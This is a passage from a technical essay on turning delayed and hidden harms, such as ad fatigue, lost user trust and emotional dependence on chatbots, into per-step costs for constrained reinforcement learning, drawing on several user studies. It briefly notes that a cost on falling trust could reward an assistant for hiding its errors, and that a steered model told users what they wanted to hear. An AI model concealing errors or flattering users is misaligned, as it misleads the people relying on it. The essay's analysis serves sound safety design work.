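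A designer who sets costs from a short experiment may underestimate the harm. The effect in Pandora's full experiment was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have shown. If Pandora had set the cost of an ad from a one-month trial, a budget of 10 units would have permitted 30 units of real harm.

The whole effect may take even longer to appear. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, in which the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise. If the effect had reached a third of its final size after one month and kept closing the remaining gap at the same rate, it would have reached 91% after six months and more than 99% after a year. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, but together they suggest that some listeners react much later than others,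 or that a single fading rate is too simple.

In that later experiment, subscriptions stabilized in less than six months. A designer who tracked only subscriptions would have stopped measuring long before listening leveled off.

Subscriptions can also give a platform a reason to annoy its users. In the earlier experiment, heavier advertising led more people to pay for the ad-free version of Pandora, which brought in some revenue. A tired user is therefore not always worth less to the platform, although the bandit models of fatigue assume so. LinkedIn has run experiments on the ads in its feed, where engagement and revenue often conflict, according to *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana et al., 2019). If fatigue can raise revenue, a platform that maximises revenue needs a separate limit on fatigue.

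Ordinary usage records are a poor substitute for these experiments. The number of ads a Pandora listener heard depended on which advertisers wanted to reach people like that listener, so listeners who heard many ads differed from those who heard few. When Goli and colleagues applied standard statistical methods to such data, the methods overstated the effect of ads on listening and got the direction of the effect on subscriptions wrong, suggesting that more ads would reduce subscriptions.

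More exposure isn't always worse. Goli and colleagues cite an experiment by Sahni in which showing slightly fewer ads on a restaurant-search site didn't change how much people used it, and another by Sahni and Zhang in which more prominent ads led people to use a search engine more. An unwanted reminder is probably more like an ad that interrupts a song than an ad that answers a search.

### Users who leave stop adding to the total

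Quartz reported that shorter sessions accounted for 18% of the fall in Pandora listening and people listening on fewer days for another 41%. The rest presumably came from people who stopped altogether, since Goli and colleagues also found a lower probability of listening at all. Someone who has left hears no more ads, so a cost counted per ad stops accumulating when the harm is greatest.

*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies an extreme version of this in theory. A system recommends one item after another, and the user leaves at the first item they dislike. If the designer assigns a cost of 1 to each disliked item, every user's total cost is exactly 1, whether they leave at once or after a hundred good recommendations, so a budget on that total can't distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

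In their example, half of the users like the first category 95% of the time and the second 79% of the time. The other half like the first category 10% of the time and the second 81% of the time. If the system always recommends the second category, users like 4.0 items on average before they leave. Always recommending the first is the best policy in their model, with an average of 9.6. But that average combines 19 items for one half of the users with about 0.1 for the other half, most of whom leave at the first recommendation. A designer who cares about lost trust should therefore assign a cost to the departure itself and check which users are leaving.

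Most users tolerate more than one bad item. According to Cao and colleagues, irrelevant content causes fatigue, which makes people leave, while similar content causes boredom, which makes each item less appealing. In their model, a user is at least as likely to continue after clicking on an item as after ignoring it.

Suppose an assistant has two reminders to send. The user would act on one with probability 0.6 and on the other with probability 0.2, and keeps reading with probability 0.9 after acting on a reminder and 0.5 after ignoring one. If the assistant sends the more useful reminder first, the user acts on 0.75 reminders on average. If it sends that reminder second, the average falls to 0.55, because the user has often stopped reading before it arrives. The chance that the user has stopped reading after both reminders is 57% in either order.

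The order of the reminders can affect the benefit without affecting the chance of losing the user, but it affects both if the reminders are similar and the user gets bored. If the first reminder makes the second only half as appealing, the chance of losing the user is 60% with the useful reminder first and 64% with it second.

### When losing trust is the right response

Asmar and Kochenderfer mainly study an agent that doesn't know how good its adviser is. The agent assigns probabilities to several possible levels of quality and revises them after each suggestion. The researchers tested it in simulated problems, including a pursuit game called Tag.

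| Agent | Poor adviser | Good adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores advice | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Makes no allowance for the adviser's quality | −13.7 | −3.3 |
| Learns the adviser's quality | −8.0 | −2.8 |

With the poor adviser, the trusting agent did worse than the one that ignored advice. These agents are programs, not people, but they illustrate that losing trust is useful when the adviser is poor and harmful when the adviser is good.

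The same reasoning can be used to calculate how much trust a person ought to lose. Suppose an assistant is either good, with 95% of its answers right, or poor, with 60% right, and a new user thinks the two are equally likely. The user's trust is the probability they assign to the assistant being good. By Bayes' rule, a right answer multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and a wrong answer multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, or one eighth.

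| Before the error | Trust before | Trust after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers yet | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Ten right answers | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| One wrong answer | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The same error lowers a new user's trust six times as much as an experienced user's, which a fixed cost per error can't represent. The order of the answers doesn't affect the final level of trust, however, because each answer multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The logarithm of the odds is therefore an exact sum, in which each error subtracts 2.08 and each right answer adds 0.46.

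This user reasons correctly but still needs between four and five right answers to make up for one error. When even a poor assistant is usually right, an error is more informative than a success. Lee and Moray's finding that trust grows slowly and drops sharply therefore doesn't show that people overreact.

The additive version gives too much credit for past good behaviour. After a hundred right answers, the assistant could make 22 errors in a row and the user would still think it as likely to be good as poor. Users wouldn't be that patient, partly because a company might have updated the assistant since it earned their trust.

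Asmar and Kochenderfer allow for this by giving the adviser a small probability of changing quality at each step. With a 5% chance of a change after each answer, the user's trust never rises above about 0.92, however many right answers the adviser gives. One error at that level reduces trust to 0.47, and it takes eight right answers to get back above 0.9.

Order now matters a great deal. Take nine right answers and one wrong one.

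| User's assumption | Error first | Error last |
|---|---|---|
| Quality never changes | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5% chance of a change after each answer | 0.87 | 0.45 |

So whether lost trust passes the reordering test can depend on what the user believes about the system, even when the user reasons perfectly. Losing a lot of trust after one late error may be sensible caution about a product that changes every few months, even if it looks like an overreaction.

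### Which losses of trust to charge

A loss of trust is unwarranted if it is larger than the evidence supports. After nine right answers and an early error, trust of about 0.87 or 0.89 is reasonable. A user whose trust is still 0.5 has a shortfall of nearly 0.4, and the designer could charge this shortfall at each session:

cost = max(0, warranted trust − actual trust)

Losing trust in an assistant that really is poor adds nothing to the cost. Trusting an assistant too much also adds nothing, although it has its own dangers.

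This formula can help interpret experimental results, such as the earlier finding that people typically regain less trust after errors than they first built up. In the model with changing quality, trust eventually returns to the same ceiling of 0.92. A shortfall would therefore be a fairly good sign that people had lost more trust than was warranted only if it remained after a long run of right answers, rather than just three or four.

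It is difficult to decide whether lost trust should be measured against the user's evidence or the assistant's true quality. A good assistant gets its first answer wrong for 5% of new users. Trust of 0.11 is the right reaction to what those users have seen, so by the first measure the cost is zero. But it's too low for the assistant they actually have, and they will miss good advice because of it, so by the second measure the cost is large.

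I think the designer should also assign a cost to some of this second kind of loss, if the assistant could have avoided it. For example, the assistant might have had reason to doubt its first answer but given it confidently anyway, or the company might have known the assistant's accuracy and not published it. The designer should then attach the cost to the overconfident answer or the missing information rather than to the fall in trust, because a cost on every fall would reward the assistant for hiding errors.

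A count of errors is not enough to separate these cases. The state would also need the user's record with the assistant, so that the designer can calculate how much trust is warranted, and a measure of actual trust, such as how often the user follows advice. That measure is ambiguous too, because a learner who ignores the assistant's answer may distrust it or may have worked out a better one.

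## Dependence on AI systems as a cost signal

Outside the learner's example, dependence has no ready-made unit. It means being less able or less willing to manage without a system, which is easy to confuse with several things that are simpler to measure.

| | Meaning | Would the user endorse it on reflection? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Many sessions, or long ones | Usually, if the sessions are useful |
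| Justified reliance | Leaving to the system what it does well enough, while knowing its limits | Yes, almost by definition |
| Attachment | An emotional bond with the system | Some users would and others wouldn't |
| Loss of skill | Being unable to do alone what one could do before | Only if the skill no longer matters to them |

One form of dependence is loss of skill, and how bad it is depends on what the person needs the skill for. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet every day has good reason to rely on it and may not mind having become slow at adding columns by hand, but a learner with an exam in June would mind a great deal if he could no longer write an essay alone. The other form is unwillingness, when someone could manage alone but feels unable to.

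*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for people who turn to an AI companion for emotional support. It defines overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the person's autonomy, rather than as reliance above a certain amount. It treats harm separately, because how someone relies on a system doesn't determine what happens to them as a result.

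Using an AI system can change what users say they endorse. A designer should therefore ask them before they start using it, during use, and again after a break.

### A four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on these questions, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey after a month without the chatbot.

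The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model. The researchers made five versions of it by training a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding the vector made the model relationship-seeking, so that it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The five versions used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The researchers randomly assigned which version each person got, whether they discussed personal problems or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

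The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones in the four-week trial. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.40 |
| How likeable it was | 5.44 |
| How helpful it was | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended (separation distress) | 6.04 |
| Feeling understood | 10.34 |
| Reliance between sessions | 2.71 |
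| Comfort in sharing personal matters | 2.47 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.83 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | 14.48 |

Attachment was highest at a strength of 0.5 and lower at 1, so a designer who toned down a very warm assistant might make people more attached to it, as in the earlier flattery example. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model corresponded to a strength of about 0.28. Scores had been rising by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

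People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Slightly over half of that change came from rising ratings of the cold versions, and the rest from falling ratings of the warm ones. A designer who measures a CMDP's reward in single sessions therefore overstates the value of warmth, because the first-session advantage is about one and a half times the average over the month.

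Separation distress, by contrast, rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, somewhat faster for the warm ones. The researchers describe this as a gap between "liking" and "wanting", a distinction used in addiction research to describe people who keep seeking an experience they enjoy less and less.

The trial found no effect of warmth on wellbeing. The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For loneliness and social connection it was 0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10. People who discussed personal problems ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy. A comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed the same, but people were not randomly assigned between those two studies.

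These null results rule out a large average effect within a month. They don't show that dependence is harmless, since someone can feel well while the service continues and struggle when it stops. But a designer can't justify a cost on attachment by citing measured damage to wellbeing in this trial.

### One more person in 23

Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. In 23.0% of participants, liking fell while separation distress rose, which they call a dependency profile. Both rose in 45.2% and both fell in 18.1%. The remaining 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more.

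For every 23 people who talked to a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person showed the dependency profile. When people discussed personal problems with a warm version instead of policy with a cold one, there was one additional case for every 11 people. These figures and the paper's odds ratios imply that the profile appeared in roughly 25% of people with a warm version and 21% with a cold one, and in roughly 27% and 18% when the topic also differed. So most people who showed the profile with a warm version would probably have shown it with a cold one too.

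The profile is also a weak sign of dependence in the ordinary sense. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a tiny fall in liking and a tiny rise in sadness are enough to fit the profile. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. Because the researchers paid people to attend on a fixed timetable, nobody could show the most familiar sign of dependence, using something more than they meant to.

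The steering vector also changed the model's tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear, not just its warmth. That tendency rose from 37% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of strengths than the trial used. Some of the attachment may therefore be a response to the model's agreement rather than its warmth.

However, the trial measured behavior as well as questionnaire answers. At the end, people could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once, and 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high as after a single session. The warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall, partly because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye. Nearly 16% of those felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

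### Whether the sessions add up

Four weeks with a warm version of the AI raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by 5.83 points, while a single session had no significant effect a month later (estimate 1.29). These results don't show that dependence appears only after repeated exposure, so they don't rule out modeling it as a sum of per-session costs.

If the 21 sessions contributed equally to the 5.83 points, each would account for about 0.3. The confidence interval in the long trial runs from 3.20 to 8.46, which implies a standard error of about 1.3. With that much noise, a trial would need roughly 300,000 people to have a good chance of detecting 0.3 points.

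The estimate of 1.29 also doesn't show that one session has no effect. If it is about as precise as the estimate from the long trial, its interval runs from about −1.3 to 3.9. That range is consistent with harm spread equally across sessions, a saturating harm that does two thirds of its damage in the first session, or a threshold harm that does none until later.

Another difference between the groups is that people in the long trial answered just after their last session, while the others had been away from the chatbot for a month. If the effect faded by a tenth per weekday, as the learner's dependence does, an additive model would predict an effect of less than 0.1 points a month after a single session.

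The weekly surveys are more informative. People who discussed personal problems scored 7.21 points higher on reliance in week 1 than people who discussed policy, and 10.06 points higher in week 4. If the week-1 difference were one week's worth of accumulated reliance, equal weekly additions would have brought it to about 29 by week 4. So either reliance saturates quickly or most of the week-1 difference didn't accumulate. The second explanation is plausible, because a conversation about a personal problem produces advice that someone can act on that week. Google's researchers faced the same problem when they separated the effects of today's ads from those of past ads. If the second explanation is right, the accumulated part is the growth of 2.85 points over three weeks.

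The regression fits a straight line over time, so it can't show whether the effect levels off. The weekly averages for separation distress depart from a straight line by jumping in the last week, which doesn't fit a fixed cost per session. The last conversation made people sadder because it was the last, so some of the distress came from losing the service, not from any earlier session.

A trial could decide the question by randomly assigning people to different numbers of warm sessions, such as 0, 5, 10 and 20, with a neutral version on the remaining days. Everyone would then use the neutral version for the same period and be measured on the same date. An additive harm would be half as large after 10 sessions as after 20. To test whether order matters, some of the people assigned 10 warm sessions would have them in the first two weeks, some in the last two, and some on alternate days.

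Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the true effect after 20 sessions is 5.83 points. A straight line then predicts 2.9 points after 10 sessions, while a saturating curve proportional to 1 − exp(−N/5) predicts 5.1. If the data were as noisy as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, telling these apart would take about 6,500 people with 10 sessions and another 6,500 with 20, each group split between warm and cold versions. A company with millions of users could run this trial, but it would be trying to create attachment in order to measure it.

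### Two studies of commercial chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

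The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice users ended up less dependent than text users, by 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one, on a scale from 1 to 5. These estimates adjust for how long people talked, but the assigned condition affected that too. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.16. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, which makes text look worse. A later revision of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

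The more robust finding is that people who chose to talk for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting scores. Daily use ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. But the trial didn't assign usage time, and people whose lives were getting worse might well have talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all increased dependence.

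Estimating how fast emotional dependence fades requires a period without the system, but people in the trial used the chatbot throughout. Their dependence after the first week predicted their dependence at the end with a coefficient of 0.76. If the remaining 24% had faded over three weeks, the rate would be about 1.3% a day. However, errors in the questionnaire lower the coefficient and lasting differences between people raise it, so it can't be used as a measure of fading.

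*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups over five weeks in 2024. In one group, 89 people were asked to use ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 people in the other carried on as usual. Attachment rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. Measured dependence did not clearly differ between the groups (a difference of −0.7 points, with a confidence interval from −11.7 to 10.3). At the end, about 15% of each group reported at least one symptom of dependence.

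This only weakly supports treating attachment and dependence separately. Attachment was measured with a single question on a five-point scale, and percentage changes look large when people start near the bottom. It was also one of 20 outcomes in the comparison, and its p-value of 0.035 wouldn't be significant after a strict correction for that many. The interval for dependence is wide enough to include a moderate change in either direction. A quarter of the participants dropped out, and the study deliberately recruited lonely people.

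The models in all three experiments date from 2024. If later models have continued to become more relationship-seeking, they may lie at a different point on the curve that Kirk and colleagues found, so their effects could be larger or smaller.

### A general drift or a few intense relationships

Two papers from 2026 give different accounts of how dependence develops. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues argue that it begins by accident, in ordinary work. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about a colleague and gets a kind reply. The good experience makes them more likely to turn to the AI next time and less likely to turn to a friend. Shi, Fang and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices shape later ones.

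Their main evidence comes from the 981 participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial, who said at the start and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the group that discussed personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The corresponding changes were 5.4% and 9.5% in the group with free topics, and negligible in the group with non-personal topics.

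Because topics were assigned at random, the difference between the groups is good evidence that personal conversations changed people's stated preferences. It is weaker evidence for path dependence, which also requires that the new preference leads to more conversations and that these strengthen the preference further. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour. The earlier analysis of the same trial also found slightly lower emotional dependence with personal topics than with free ones, so which kind of conversation looks worse can depend on the questionnaire.

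Adding up costs still works if path dependence is real. Suppose a learner asks for a finished task in 10% of sessions, each finished task raises that chance by 5 percentage points, and the assistant grants every request. One extra task in session 1 then leads to about three more by session 30. Each later task has its own cost when it happens, so the total is still correct. But the state has to include the learner's current inclination to ask, and training has to run over the whole course, because an assistant that learned from single sessions would miss three quarters of the cost of that first task.

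The total becomes wrong if later requests go to another company's system. Shi and colleagues want regulation to cover general-purpose assistants and to follow people's behaviour over time, partly for reasons like this. Their proposal to limit an assistant's memory of emotional conversations has less support, because memory made little difference to most outcomes in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

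Nguyen and colleagues found a much more uneven pattern in 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They marked each user message for 14 behaviours related to overreliance, such as deferring to the AI on emotional decisions. At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the histories but in only 9.8% of user messages. Five histories contained 61% of the marked messages. Visible harm linked to the AI, such as distress or loss of confidence, appeared in 10.5% of histories.

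A designer could assign a cost to each marked message, but the total would mostly measure behaviour other than dependence. Sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a real companion made up 62% of instances, and many users would endorse both. Returning compulsively, which is much closer to dependence, appeared once. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that systems should respond to recurring combinations of behaviours instead of isolated ones. A fixed cost per message conflicts with that recommendation, because the same message means more in some histories than in others.

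Automatic detection adds its own errors. Language models did reasonably well on 12 of the 14 behaviours in tests where one message in five was a true case, but only about 1.4% of user messages in these histories showed emotional dependence. A detector that catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of other messages would have a precision of 80% in the test but only about 19% in use, so about four in five charges to the budget would be mistakes.

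The two accounts lead to different budgets. A limit on average exposure is reasonable if ordinary use affects everyone a little, but if most of the harm occurs in a few relationships, the average will barely reflect it. The donated histories can't settle which account is right, because they come from volunteers on companion apps and show only the harms that people mentioned to the AI.

Developers' published figures don't show how common dependence is either. According to Shi and colleagues, company reports put emotional support at about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude. This could mean that 3% of each user's interactions are emotional, or that 3% of users have only emotional interactions. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's own study covered more than 40 million ChatGPT interactions. Nguyen and colleagues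 cite earlier work that found emotional conversations concentrated among a small number of users. All of these figures describe exposure. Measuring dependence would require counting how many users struggle when they stop, and tracking how that number changes with months of use.

### Testing what people can do alone

The main results of these studies concern feelings, preferences and conversations. None of these results comes from testing whether people had lost a skill, which is the form of dependence in the learner's example. Questionnaires are poorly suited to detecting this kind of dependence because a learner who has never had to work alone may not know anything is missing, and someone can enjoy a tutoring system without learning from it.

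The designer can test for dependence directly by withdrawing the assistant and giving the learner a task. The designer can record both whether the learner attempts the task and how well they do when required to attempt it, to separate willingness from ability. Someone who refuses to start but does well when required to has a different problem from someone who tries and fails.

A low score still doesn't prove that a learner lost a skill, because the learner may never have had it. The designer needs a score from before the course and a comparison with similar learners who had more coaching or no assistance. Random assignment matters here, as it does with ads, because the learners who ask to have the most tasks done for them were often struggling already.

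Testing also requires withholding help from the learner. If one session in ten is unaided, a 30-session course has three tests. Three scores are too few to estimate one person's ability precisely, especially if the tasks vary in difficulty. Three scores from each of a few hundred learners can show whether doing more tasks for people leaves them less able on average. That is enough to set a cost per task, but not to determine how dependent a particular learner is.

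### Measures that could serve as a cost

| Measure | Interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Performance without the assistant | Every few weeks, and some time after the course | Takes help away from the learner |
| Distress or disruption when access stops | At planned breaks | Rises when people expect to lose access for good |
| Use beyond what the person intended | Weekly | Relies on the person's own stated intention |
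| Preference for AI over people for personal problems | Monthly | May not match what people do |
| Overreliance behaviours in conversation | Every session, as a warning | Many false alarms |

For the learner, unassisted performance is the best choice because it measures what the exam will require. For a companion chatbot, distress during a break and unintended use are closer to what is wrong with dependence. Minutes of use and attachment shouldn't be costs by themselves, since a budget on either would restrict people who use a system in ways they would endorse. These two measures can still help identify whom to ask about dependence.

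The interval matters because these measures change slowly. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week on a 100-point scale, and a bad day could easily move one person's answer by more than that. A cost based on weekly changes would be mostly noise for an individual, though it could work when averaged over a large group.

But such an average can hide large harms to a few people, as the average budget did for the learners. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, separation distress fell over the month in nearly a third of participants, and in an average these declines offset increases in others. Limiting the share of people whose dependence passes a set level would avoid this, especially if the designer checks that share separately for heavy users and for people who were lonely at the start.

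The averages leave out minors, because Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults and Nguyen and colleagues analysed histories from adults. Yet Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey in which 12% of US teenagers said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. A cost estimated from these studies could be far too low for a fifteen-year-old.

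## Turning delayed and hidden harm into a per-step cost

An assistant has to decide in March whether to write an essay for a learner, but the exam that will show whether he can write one alone is in June. The possible harm, dependence on the assistant, is delayed because it shows up long after the actions that caused it. It is also latent because nobody observes it directly, only the scores, answers and behaviour that partly reflect it. Some harms are only delayed or only latent. A cancelled subscription is easy to see but may come months after the reminders that led to it, while a user's irritation at a reminder is immediate but hidden.

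A monthly survey doesn't solve either problem, because a CMDP needs a cost for each action in each state. Suppose a learner's dependence score rises from 40 to 46 in a month with 7 finished tasks and 13 coaching sessions. Splitting the 6 points equally among all 20 gives each a cost of 0.3, so the assistant has no reason to prefer coaching. Splitting them among only the 7 tasks gives each a cost of 0.86, but that assumes the tasks caused the whole rise. Part of it may have come from a hard month at school.

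### Charging a flagged behaviour

The simplest cost signal uses a visible behaviour as a stand-in for the harm:

c(s, a) = w × f(s, a)

Here f is 1 if a detector flags the step and 0 otherwise, and w is the average harm per flag. This assumes that harm is proportional to the number of flags and that w stays the same when the assistant changes its behaviour.

False alarms break the second assumption. Take the earlier detector, which catches 80% of messages showing emotional dependence and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 1.4% of messages are true cases, it flags about 6.05% of all messages. If the assistant halves the number of true cases, the detector still flags about 5.53%, so the assistant's cost falls by only about 9% even though the harm has halved.

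A learned detector may also react to wording. Safe RLHF trains a language model using separate learned models of reward and cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF's cost model for learning from comparisons between pairs of answers, because it must give one answer a higher cost even when both are harmless. In two examples, Safe RLHF's cost model gave harmless answers scores of 0.80 and 0.70 and classed them as unsafe, while the paper's own model gave them 0.05 and 0.35. These examples show that the error can happen, but they come from a paper proposing a competing method and are too few to show how common it is.

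### Predicting the late outcome from early signs

Doctors often use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, because they can measure it years earlier. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signs into one prediction of the late outcome:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Y is the late outcome, S the early signs, and X what the researcher knew about the person beforehand. The researcher estimates μ from older records that contain the early signs and the late outcome, then applies it to a newer experiment that contains the treatment and the early signs. The difference in average μ between the experiment's groups is the predicted long-term effect.

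For the learner, the early signs might be his score on a short unaided quiz and the number of tasks he attempts alone. Suppose an experiment shows that five extra finished tasks lower the quiz score by 4 points and unaided attempts by 2. If each quiz point in older records goes with 0.5 exam marks and each unaided attempt with 1 mark, the predicted loss is 4 marks, or 0.8 per finished task. The designer could also set the cost of each session to the change in μ after it, which gives another telescoping sum.

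The method rests on three assumptions:

- Within the experiment, who gets the treatment is as good as random once the researcher allows for X.
- The treatment affects the late outcome only through the early signs, and no hidden factor influences both.
- The same early signs predict the same late outcome in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had followed welfare recipients for nine years. The programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers withheld the later Riverside results and tried to predict them using records from three other places in California. They estimated an effect of 1.1 points from one quarter of early data and 6.1 points from six quarters. Averaging the effect over the first six quarters gave 11.7 points, which was too high because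 the effect was large at first and then faded.

A designer who set the cost after one quarter would therefore have set it at about a sixth of the right amount, and one who assumed that the early effect would last would have set it at nearly double the right amount. Nobody could have known that six quarters were enough without the nine years of results. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of surrogate indices that have passed such tests, but no such library exists for dependence on an assistant.

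The second assumption is the most likely to fail. In one of their examples, clicks predict purchases as long as the advertisements are informative. Clickbait raises clicks without raising interest in the product, so clicks no longer predict purchases. Adding time spent on the website as a second predictor reduces the error. A hidden factor can even reverse the sign of an effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that engagement may rise in the short term while retention falls in the long term.

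Such reversals are rare, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. But those that do occur look a lot like fatigue and lost trust. When Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications, people spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into refining their searches but gradually came back less often. Platforms also tend to stop obviously bad changes early, so they have fewer long-run results for checking predictions of harm than for checking predictions of benefit.

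### Estimating the harm level with a filter

Another approach keeps a running estimate of the hidden harm level. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent can't see the state, so it holds a belief, which is the probability of each possible state given everything observed so far. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes how to convert the problem into an ordinary decision process by treating the belief as the state, which works because the belief summarises the whole history. An action's cost is then its average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. In the constrained version, defined in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the expected total cost from the initial belief must stay within a limit.

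As in the telescoping argument, the cost can be the expected change in the harm level, now averaged over the belief b:

c(b, a) = E[hₜ₊₁ − hₜ | b, a]

Suppose the assistant estimates the learner's dependence at 4 and does a task. A tenth of the old level fades and the task adds 1, so the predicted level is 4.6 and the cost is 0.6. A short quiz then gives an estimate of 6.6. Because one quiz is unreliable, the filter moves the predicted level only a fifth of the way towards 6.6, to 5.0.

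The cost leaves out the correction of 0.4. If the model is right, corrections average zero, so the costs still add up to the true average change in dependence. If the corrections are consistently positive, the model underestimates the harm of a task or overestimates how fast that harm fades. A designer who wants a limit for each learner should include the corrections in the cost, since only they reflect how a learner differs from the average.

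The filter requires a model of how exposure changes the hidden harm level and how that level affects what the assistant observes. Observations alone can't even determine the unit of harm. If the designer doubles every harm level and halves its assumed effect on quiz scores, the model predicts the same scores, but a budget of 10 allows half as much harm. The designer has to define the unit in terms of something observable, such as one lost exam mark.

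Hidden states also reduce the reward an agent can earn within a budget. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares policies for an agent that crosses a grid with unsafe cells. With a cost limit of about 0.69, the best policy with access to the agent's position earned 4.162, while an approximately optimal policy with noisy observations earned 3.426, 18% less. The uncertain agent tended to keep to the edge of the grid. An assistant might be similarly cautious and only coach a learner who could safely have had more help.

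### Learning the severity of whole histories

It may be easier to judge a whole course than any session in it. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, start from labels of this kind. Their example is a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians. People may put up with this occasionally but not often, and the car's state has no count of puddles. The method has three steps:

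1. A person labels each complete trajectory (the full record of states and actions) as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one.
2. An algorithm fits a finite-state controller, a small machine that moves between a few internal nodes as it reads the trajectory and outputs a severity at the end. Nobody observes the nodes, so the algorithm alternates between estimating which nodes the machine passed through and improving its transition probabilities.
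3. The planner adds the current node to the state and solves a linear programme in the visit counts. It limits how often each severity occurs and how much of the original reward the agent may give up.

The third step turns the labels into a per-step cost. If u is the current node, the cost is

c(u, s, a) = P(the trajectory ends now with a severe label | u, s, a)

which is zero until the last step. The controller is a form of state augmentation, except that the algorithm learns from data what the extra variable should record.

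Srivastava and colleagues tested the method in two simulated 15 × 15 grids. In one, an agent pushed a box across a room, and the side effect was severe if it dirtied more than a quarter of a rug. A four-node controller classified 67% of new trajectories correctly, and an eight-node one classified 91%, after training on only 75 examples. In the other, a driving task, a seven-node controller classified 89% correctly after training on 300 examples.

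The original policy caused a side effect in about 97% of box-pushing runs and all driving runs. When the planner could give up 20% of the original performance, it avoided every side effect in both tasks. When it could give up only 15%, it found no solution for the box-pushing task. An alternative method that uses per-step penalties barely improved on the original policy.

This comparison provides little evidence about whether judging whole histories helps. The rival method also failed when the side effects depended on single steps, which Srivastava and colleagues attribute to how it divides the permitted loss of reward among states. The box-pushing test was also easier than it looks, because it ruled out even mild side effects. The agent therefore had to keep the rug almost perfectly clean, and a per-step cost on every push over the rug, with a budget of zero, would have required much the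 same.

Besides labels, the method needs someone to supply the controller's input features, such as puddles and speed, and that person must already suspect what matters. The paper leaves noisy labels to future work, although labels for dependence would certainly be noisy. A controller would also need at least 16 nodes to tell 14 tasks from 15 exactly, twice as many as the largest useful controller in these tests.

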